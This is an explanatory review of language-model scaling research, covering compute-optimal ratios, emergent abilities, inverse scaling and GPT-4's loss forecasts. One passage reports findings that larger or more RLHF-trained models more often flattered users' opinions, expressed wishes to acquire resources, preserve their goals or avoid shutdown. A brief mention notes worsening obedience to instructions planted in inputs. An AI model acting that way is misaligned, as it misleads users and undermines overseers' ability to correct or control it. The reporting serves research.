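DeepMind attributed its disagreement with OpenAI partly to the learning rate, which developers usually raise early in a run and then lower gradually. OpenAI had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models, and used the loss at intermediate points to estimate the results of shorter runs. At those points the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short training look less effective than it was and contributed to OpenAI's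 conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data. They also pointed to the size of OpenAI's models, many of which had under 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had over 500 million.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives a version of the first explanation, attributing the error to extrapolation from the early part of training. But DeepMind had shown only that a badly matched learning-rate decay raises the loss, not that it changes the best split between model size and data.

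Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that. They reproduced OpenAI's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one thing at a time. These are their exponents for the best model size on a dataset of web pages:

| Step | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduce OpenAI's method | 0.84 |
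| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw measurement was 0.88, which it then adjusted for having used a single batch size.

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI excluded this layer and the embeddings when it counted a model's parameters. This barely changes the count for a large model but removes most of the parameters from a tiny one. The smallest model in the reproduction has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it, while the largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without it. A 174-fold range of sizes therefore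 looks like a 2,500-fold range, and model size seems to grow much faster than it does.

The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the best total training length for some of the small ones. At low compute budgets, models had to train on more text than they should have needed, just to finish the warmup. Once compute was large enough to get past the warmup, the best amount of text grew only slowly, so it seemed best to use most of the extra compute on a larger model.

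Matching the decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last step reached 0.50 with no decay at all. Porian and colleagues concluded that DeepMind had the right law and the wrong explanation. (Decay still lowers the loss, and helps more as compute grows. It just has little effect on the best split.)

Pearce and Song had reached a similar conclusion with almost no experiments, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes OpenAI had used, and counted parameters as OpenAI had. With DeepMind's constants, this gave an exponent of 0.74, although the formula itself implies about 0.46. As a check, they trained five tiny models and analysed the runs twice. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

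Pearce and Song conclude that the parameter count is the main cause of the difference, but in the step-by-step corrections of Porian and colleagues it accounts for only a little over a third. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, not the raw one. The study by Porian and colleagues is the better evidence because it used about a thousand times as much compute and tested the warmup, which Pearce and Song did not identify as a cause. Both studies found that decay was not the main cause, and both support an exponent close to 0.5.

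Porian and colleagues also noticed that two mistakes nearly cancelled on a plot of loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made the losses of small models too high, and leaving out the output layer made their compute look too low. As a result, the curve from OpenAI's method lay almost on top of the fully corrected one. This helps explain why nobody caught the error sooner, since anyone who checked the trend line would have found it smooth and roughly right, even though the advice drawn from the same runs was badly off.

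The scaling law behind this advice fitted its own data very well, but following the advice wasted compute for two years. A corrected version of DeepMind's formula, described below, implies that a model with about 47 billion parameters, trained on about 890 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute. For Megatron-Turing NLG, a third of the compute would have been enough, though the formula is less reliable for models trained on so little text per parameter. Oversized models also use more compute each time someone runs them.

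### Recovering the data from a picture

DeepMind did not publish a table of its runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, recovered many of them from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. The plot was a vector graphic, a file that stores the coordinates and colour of each point. A point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team recovered 245 runs, set aside five that had very little text per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted DeepMind's formula to the remaining 240.

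Their constants differed from DeepMind's, which fitted the recovered points badly. Part of the problem was rounding. DeepMind's paper gave β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13 percent.

The rest came from the fitting software, which was supposed to keep adjusting the constants until the error stopped falling. It stopped early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers too small. DeepMind's authors confirmed this.

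| | Published | Before rounding | Refitted by Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Gap | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.026 |

The predicted losses barely change, but the gap in predicted loss between the two models shrinks by more than half. Neither model changed, so the MMLU gap is still 7.6 points. Anyone who had calculated how many MMLU points a given drop in loss was worth would therefore have had to more than double the answer in 2024. The estimate of the irreducible loss also rose by 0.12, several times the revised gap between the two models.

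The refit resolved the disagreement between DeepMind's three methods. The original fit implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods. With the revised constants, α times Chinchilla's size term and β times its data term are both 0.028, so the model is almost exactly at the best split of compute between model size and data.

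The early stop had also produced implausibly narrow error bars. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent from its formula. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. With that much uncertainty, the data are consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

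Sun and Xiao (2026) later tested this check in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. They decoded 115 runs from another plot in DeepMind's paper, one that shows loss as a position instead of a colour. They got an exponent of about 0.50 and a range more than 40 times wider than DeepMind's, so errors in reading colours can't explain the result.

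Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that none of the parameter counts DeepMind reported for 50 models matched what the standard formula gives from the models' listed dimensions, with discrepancies as large as 15 percent. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 with either set of counts. When they deliberately distorted the counts, multiplying each by a constant left the ratio flat as compute grew, but adding a constant to each made it rise or fall. Leaving out embeddings has roughly the same effect as adding a constant, which fits the explanations of OpenAI's error.

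DeepMind did not release the Chinchilla model, and these checks depended on details it could easily have left out: a plot in the right file format, comments in a source file and a table of model dimensions. Porian and colleagues could likewise reproduce the 2020 study because OpenAI had published its batch size, warmup and method of counting parameters. If either company had published only its recommended split, outsiders would have had to repeat hundreds of training runs to check it.

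### Where the ratio stands now

The equal-growth rule has held up better than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives the rule from theory. If the size and data terms shrink with the same exponent, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant at a value set by the coefficients A and B. DeepMind's runs agree well with this. The derivation would also allow the best ratio to differ between datasets or model designs while the rule still held.

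The best ratio of training tokens to parameters does seem to differ between studies. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), it was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute grew. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares Transformers with an updated version of the older LSTM design, reports a ratio that falls as models get larger. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds to earlier criticism of DeepMind's estimation methods. It describes systematic biases in the parabola fits used in the fixed-budget method, which lead to misallocated compute at large scale.

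The most direct challenge is to the formula. Because it simply adds a size term to a data term, it implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, found that this is not so: increasing both together helps more than the formula allows. As a result, it is accurate in the middle of the tested range and off by several percent where size and data are most out of balance. They raise the sum of the two terms to an adjustable power k:

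L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value links model size and data, as OpenAI's 2020 formula did. Allowing other values reduced the average error in predicting much larger models from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent on Meta's own runs, but only from 2.5 percent to 2.3 percent on another team's, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The two formulas' recommended ratios of data to model size diverge as compute grows, and Videau and colleagues estimate that they differ by a factor of 100 at the compute used for frontier models.

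Many developers no longer aim for the compute-optimal ratio because it leaves out the cost of running the model after training. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the ratio implies. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), for example, Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google trained a Gemma model of the same size on 6 trillion, about 860 per parameter.

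## Abilities that did not improve smoothly with scale

Chinchilla's gains over Gopher varied widely from one benchmark to another. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind, Google and Anthropic described tasks on which larger models improved little, improved suddenly or got worse, and an OpenAI researcher co-wrote a similar study. The main developers published these results even though a company that builds large models has a reason to report averages and leave out tasks that didn't improve. The models are now several generations old, and later ones have overcome many of the failures, but the studies are still useful evidence on link 2 of the chain (lower loss gives better benchmark scores).

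### Gopher's uneven gains

Gopher was the largest of six models that DeepMind trained on the same dataset for 300 billion tokens each. The other five had between 44 million and 7.1 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested the family on 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models*. Because the training data was the same, any difference in scores comes from model size and the extra compute that a larger model uses.

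For each task, the team measured Gopher's relative improvement over the best smaller model, so a rise from 40 to 50 percent accuracy counts as a 25 percent improvement.

| Gopher's gain over the best smaller model | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| None, or a loss | 16 |
| Up to 25 percent | 57 |
| More than 25 percent | 79 |

The largest gain was in detecting figures of speech, where accuracy rose from 16.8 to 52.7 percent. On a high-school reading exam, the models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters scored between 26 and 31 percent, and Gopher scored 71.6 percent. Accuracy also improved a lot in medicine, science and the humanities.

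Mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense improved much less, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues wrote that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough on certain kinds of mathematical or logical problem. The small gains have different causes. The smaller models were already fairly good at common sense, so there was less room to improve. Gopher also trailed other companies' models at predicting the text of mathematics problems, and the team suspected that its tokenizer represented numbers poorly. If so, that result came from a design fault and is little evidence about the effects of scale.

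In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones when they had to rely on what they had learned in training, but they were no better at telling false claims from claims that nobody had enough information to settle. The team concluded that the larger models knew more facts but did not yet have a deeper understanding of misinformation.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it includes no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a gap of about 40 times. The comparison shows how much performance on a task improved across that gap, but not whether the improvement was gradual.

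The forecast about mathematics is hard to judge. AI systems have since become very strong at mathematics, but developers used reinforcement learning and long written-out reasoning as well as larger models, so the improvement doesn't refute a claim about scale alone.

### Sudden jumps

Kaplan, Brown and Henighan, who led OpenAI's three scaling papers of 2020, later moved to Anthropic. All three co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which argues that a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly. The paper compares this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

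"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abilities that improved abruptly with scale. The first is GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second is MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, on which smaller versions of Gopher scored below 30 percent and Gopher scored 60 percent. The models in these two examples were far apart in size. They were closer together in the third, which makes it better evidence of abruptness. When Google's researchers had language models write short programs, the share that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 percent as model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

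Ganguli and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that a model can acquire an ability nobody intended. They asked models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they opposed. Accuracy rose with size to 63 percent, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

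The term "emergent abilities" became common after Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google, DeepMind and two universities collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Performance on such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues also applied the term to techniques that help only above a certain model size.

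| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters at which it appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-digit addition, with training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Word problems in mathematics, with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
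| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The threshold for a given task can differ between models. LaMDA, unlike GPT-3, got extra training on addition, so their rows are only loosely comparable, but they suggest how far a threshold can move when the method changes. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored near chance, while a version of PaLM, Google's newer model, did better with less than half as many parameters. They suggest better data and design changes as possible reasons.

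WiC is the clearest case of a failure that more scale removed. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 failed at it and suspected, wrongly, that the cause was reading only from left to right. Chinchilla failed too. But PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored above chance once Google had scaled it to 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

### Jumps and the choice of metric

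Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps appear because all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The probability p equals e^(-loss), where the loss is the model's loss on each token of the answer. Now suppose there are five models, each much larger than the last, and this loss halves from one model to the next.

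| Model | Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| C | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| D | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| E | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises steadily and by less at each step. The share of fully correct answers is almost zero for A and B, then climbs to 61 percent. On a test with 100 questions, model A would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher who had only A and B might conclude that the ability was absent. (Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves have a similar shape.)

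"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance appeared to jump as the models got larger. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. A larger set of questions showed that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right.

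The team then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92 percent of those claims involved two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy has its own threshold. If a model chooses between two options and its probability for the right one rises from 49 to 51 percent on every question, its score goes from 0 to 100 percent. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which depends on the size of the probability and not just on which option the model ranked highest.

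Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady improvement, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling while the scores were still flat. However, they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, and they could not use their loss measurements to predict where a jump would occur.

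The metric explanation is a convincing account of what happens inside the models, since it requires no sudden change there and its predictions held up. It is weaker on forecasting, because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models' answers and did not predict the scores of an untested model. Their arithmetic results also come from only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

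All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Forecasting when a model will be useful for such work requires predicting the exact-match score, and small errors in the smooth curve become large errors in that score. In the example above, a forecaster who expected model D's per-token accuracy and got model E's would be off by less than 5 points on per-token accuracy but by 24 points on whole answers. The forecaster would also need the loss on that particular task, which the loss on general text doesn't provide.

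### Larger models that did worse

All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual rise look like a jump, but it doesn't explain why scores would fall as models grow. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) predicted that this would happen on some questions and built a benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, to show it. Hilton worked at OpenAI and the other two at Oxford. They reasoned that people often write false things, so a model that predicts text better should repeat popular misconceptions more faithfully.

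TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the 175-billion-parameter version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Across the GPT-3, GPT-2, GPT-Neo/J and UnifiedQA families, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, had the best score of any model at 58 percent, compared with 94 percent for a person.

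The scoring and the choice of questions could both have made larger models look worse. The researchers counted any answer that asserted nothing false as truthful, including "no comment", and small models gave more empty answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question. The researchers had also tried out 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept the ones it didn't consistently get right, which counts against that model. They had not done this with GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Together, these results make imitation the most likely explanation for much of the decline.

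Lin and colleagues thought that a GPT-3 five times larger was unlikely to score dramatically better, and that scaling would work best when combined with other techniques, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Three months later, DeepMind reported that the Gopher family improved with size on the multiple-choice version, and that Gopher was the first model to do clearly better than chance. Chinchilla did better still when its prompt included ten examples, although Lin and colleagues had warned that giving examples would probably overstate truthfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, also reversed the trend. The decline therefore held for the models Lin and colleagues tested, but not for language models in general.

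RLHF can cause problems of its own. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters after 0 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. To cover many behaviours cheaply, they used language models to write the test questions, producing 154 datasets. Human raters judged that about 95 percent of the examples they checked were correctly labelled.

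Larger models more often repeated the user's opinion back, a behavior called sycophancy, and more often gave answers that expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More RLHF made models express stronger political views and more often express a wish not to be shut down, but it also reduced gender bias and the tendency to argue that the ends justify the means. Perez and colleagues cautioned that such answers show only what text a model produces, not that it wants anything.

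In Anthropic's results, sycophancy grew with model size even without any RLHF. A reply, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, disputes that this holds for OpenAI's base models. If the reply is right, model size alone would not explain the trend, which may depend on Anthropic's training data or methods.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, to find out how common such declines were (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Open Philanthropy funded the contest. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, along with results on GPT-3 models. Anthropic and DeepMind then ran the entries on models that the entrants couldn't use, to rule out examples that worked only on GPT-3. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none won a second prize or the grand prize.

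People find the winning tasks easy. Human raters agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models got them wrong:

| Suggested cause | Example from a winning task |
| --- | --- |
| The model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt | End a famous quotation with a different word (Memo Trap) |
| It imitates a common human error | Conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false (Modus Tollens) |
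| It does an easier task that looks similar | Round to significant figures when a wrong option rounds to decimal places (Sig Figs) |
| Correct examples in the prompt mislead it | Judge whether a losing bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won (Hindsight Neglect) |

The contest showed that such tasks exist, but it couldn't measure how common they are because entrants were looking for them. Some of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest.

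On six tasks, performance fell and then rose again with size. On one, it rose throughout. Only four tasks still got steadily worse. Adding one worked example to the prompt was enough to make those four trends U-shaped or flat. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped further, and PaLM models of every size then answered nearly all the Modus Tollens questions correctly. (Longer reasoning doesn't always help: *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which it lowers accuracy.)

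Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task instead and gets the real one wrong, and a large model can tell the two apart. They did not test this explanation, and they warned that a U-shaped curve does not mean a model has solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues noted that the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Memo Trap, Resisting Correction (repeating a sentence without fixing its mistakes) and questions containing "not".

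GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did well on three of the five tasks for which OpenAI shared results with the organisers, had mixed results on a fourth, and did poorly on the fifth, Memo Trap. OpenAI separately reported that GPT-4 solved Hindsight Neglect. On a task that tested whether a model would obey an instruction planted in its input, performance improved with size at first and then got worse, so extrapolating from smaller models is risky whether their performance is rising or falling.

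Some larger models fail on problems that smaller ones solve. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems in standard benchmarks, using open models with up to 405 billion parameters. These problems make up 4 to 11 percent of each benchmark. On them, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 percent, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54 percent. Selecting problems on which large models did badly is bound to exaggerate the effect, because some of those failures will be due to chance. But the declines appeared in four families of models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

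### Failed tasks and the case for transformative AI

Companies did report negative results on particular tasks, but the charge that they reported none is closer to the truth for the premise that scaling leads to transformative AI. A negative result about that premise would have to show that models with better scores were no better at real work (link 3), or that better work changed research and the economy little (link 4). None of these studies was designed to test either possibility.

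The Gopher and TruthfulQA papers came closest to arguing against scaling, because both doubted that scale alone would fix an important weakness. But the TruthfulQA paper also recommended fine-tuning, which developers went on to use. Its result is evidence against the view that pretraining on more text is enough, but not against the view that larger models combined with better post-training will fix the problem.

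The prize organisers did ask for practical importance, and they gave no second or grand prize largely because many of the tasks that showed inverse scaling did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences. They still thought the tasks pointed to failures that could matter in practice. The contest therefore left link 3 open, because it found neither a serious failure at real work nor evidence that larger models would avoid one.

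Emergence makes the premise harder to refute. If an ability can appear without warning, a model's failure at a task today is weak evidence that a larger model will fail. Wei and colleagues described the tasks that models could not yet do as prime candidates for future emergence, although they also wrote that some abilities might never emerge. WiC shows that such optimism can be right. But without a forecast of when an ability should appear, its continued absence can't count against the premise.

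Ganguli and colleagues argued that unpredictable abilities did not weaken the business case for larger models. They wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment because a company can estimate what a model will cost, and can also estimate the return if something valuable improves smoothly with loss. A company doesn't need to know which search queries a new model will answer better, as long as it answers more of them well. To illustrate this, they used language models to recommend products and found that larger models did it better. The experiment measured performance on another task but did not measure the economic return.

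## The predictions in OpenAI's GPT-4 report

Most of the results above were known before anyone fitted a curve to them. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that describes two forecasts the company made before it had the results, one of the model's final loss and the other of its success at writing short programs.

OpenAI had a practical reason to make forecasts. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI needed training methods that would behave the same way at every size. In its launch post, OpenAI says it rebuilt its training software over two years and used GPT-3.5, the previous model, as a first "test run" to find bugs. It calls GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance, which doesn't show whether it had tried and failed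 to predict the performance of earlier models.

### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI fitted this formula to smaller models that it had trained in the same way as GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, b is a negative exponent, and c is the irreducible loss. GPT-3's loss had followed a plain power law, without c, but c matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The middle column follows a curve with c = 0.95, and the last column follows a plain power law that passes through that curve's values at 10^-6 and 10^-4.

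| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss with a floor | Loss without a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-8 | 4.95 | 4.46 |
| 10^-6 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 10^-4 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

Without the floor, the predicted loss would have been almost a third too low. The only sign of this error in the small runs is the mismatch in the first row, so the forecast depends on having runs over a wide range of sizes.

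The test data was OpenAI's internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training set. OpenAI chose the codebase because it was large and convenient, and measured loss because loss is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute. Private code guards well against contamination, but it is only one kind of text, and results can differ between kinds. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, for example, was several times larger on old books than on web pages. An accurate forecast for code therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate one for English prose.

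OpenAI says the runs in the fit used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4, which could refer to the largest run or the smallest. In its launch post, OpenAI says the models used 10,000 times less compute, which suggests that even the largest run was smaller by about that factor. The gap was wide on either reading, because according to the report's abstract, no model behind its forecasts used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

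OpenAI reported that the forecast was very accurate, and on its chart GPT-4 falls on the dotted line marking the prediction, at about 1.2 bits per word. (Bits are the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2, and 1.2 bits is about 0.83 nats.) OpenAI said it made the forecast to check its training software. The result is evidence both that the software worked and that the power law continued. A miss would have been harder to interpret, because either the software or the power law could have failed.

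### Forecasting success at coding

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 programming problems, each solved by writing a short Python function. An answer passes if it gives the correct results on a set of tests. OpenAI wanted to forecast something easier to interpret than loss, so it chose the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass.

It did not forecast the ordinary average of the pass rates. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms and reversed the sign, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

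−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. The measure is calculated in the same way as the loss, with the chance of solving a problem in place of the probability of the next token. If a model passes one problem 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, the ordinary average is 26 percent. The average of the negative logarithms is 2.30, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10 percent. The measure therefore gives a lot of weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

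The logarithm turns what looks like a sudden improvement into a straight line on suitable axes. Suppose the measure halves with every hundredfold increase in compute:

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Average negative log | Typical pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100,000 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 1/10 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 49% |

You could work out the last row from the first two. These numbers are also invented. OpenAI made this kind of prediction using models trained on at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a shorter extrapolation than the one for the loss.

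The method fails when a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually yield no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, so it would be excluded. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems altogether. It hypothesised that the same law holds for all the problems, but it had to exclude those where an ability might seem to appear suddenly, which are also those where a forecast would be most useful.

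OpenAI sorted the remaining 149 problems into six buckets (about 25 each, if equal in size) by how well smaller models had done on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest bucket, where it could estimate the pass rates of several smaller models accurately, and its forecast was very close. It reported that its forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

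It seems odd that the forecast failed where the model was strongest, and OpenAI doesn't explain it. This may be because the pass-rate formula, unlike the loss formula, has no floor, so it implies that a large enough model passes every problem every time. Suppose a bucket has 25 easy problems, each with a forecast pass rate of 99 percent. If GPT-4 matches the forecast on 24 of them but passes the last only half the time, perhaps because its description is ambiguous, the average pass rate drops only from 99 to 97 percent. But the average negative logarithm of the pass rate is almost four times the forecast. The miss in the easiest bucket may therefore have been small in practical terms, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without the numbers.

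### What an outsider can check

| | Loss | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | Private code | Public problems, minus the 15 hardest |
| When OpenAI recorded the forecast | Shortly after training began | Before training ended |
| Information used | No partial results from the run | Only what was available before training |
| Published outcome | One chart | A chart for one bucket and a sentence on the other five |

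Both forecasts came before the final results, but the evidence for this is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI wrote that it had "registered" the HumanEval forecasts but did not name an outside party that held them. It published both forecasts only with their outcomes, so it could have left out others that failed.

Both charts show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Dividing every compute figure by the same number changes a but not the exponent b or the floor c, so a reader could still estimate b and c by refitting the curve to points read off the loss chart. This would test whether the published points support the published line, but not whether OpenAI left out runs that didn't fit.

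The more serious limit is that nobody else can use the result. The report doesn't give GPT-4's parameter count, training tokens or FLOP, so other researchers cannot compare the model with the Chinchilla formula or work out what a model with ten times the compute should achieve. They also can't measure another model's loss on OpenAI's private code. Outsiders could test GPT-4 on HumanEval, which is public, but they didn't have the smaller models used for the forecast. By contrast, Besiroglu and colleagues could find DeepMind's fitting error because DeepMind had published a formula with its constants and a plot with real units on its axes.

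### Abilities that remained hard to predict

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, the Inverse Scaling Prize task about judging bets. If someone pays $10 for a 90 percent chance of winning $100 and wins nothing, the bet was still wise, because the expected gain was $80. But in the worked examples given to the model, every wise bet had won, so the model could easily learn to judge bets by their results.

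Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the line from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do worst of all, and OpenAI presented the reversal as a finding, not a prediction it had made. One reversal is also weak evidence that performance on other tasks will reverse, and GPT-4 still did poorly on Memo Trap, another of the prize's winning tasks.

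Later work on multiple-choice tests shows that HumanEval was in some ways a favourable choice for a forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of open models on a dozen such benchmarks. The team included all three people who wrote the 2023 paper that called emergent abilities a mirage. For each question, they measured how closely the result tracked training compute at each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score.

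On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the researchers divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

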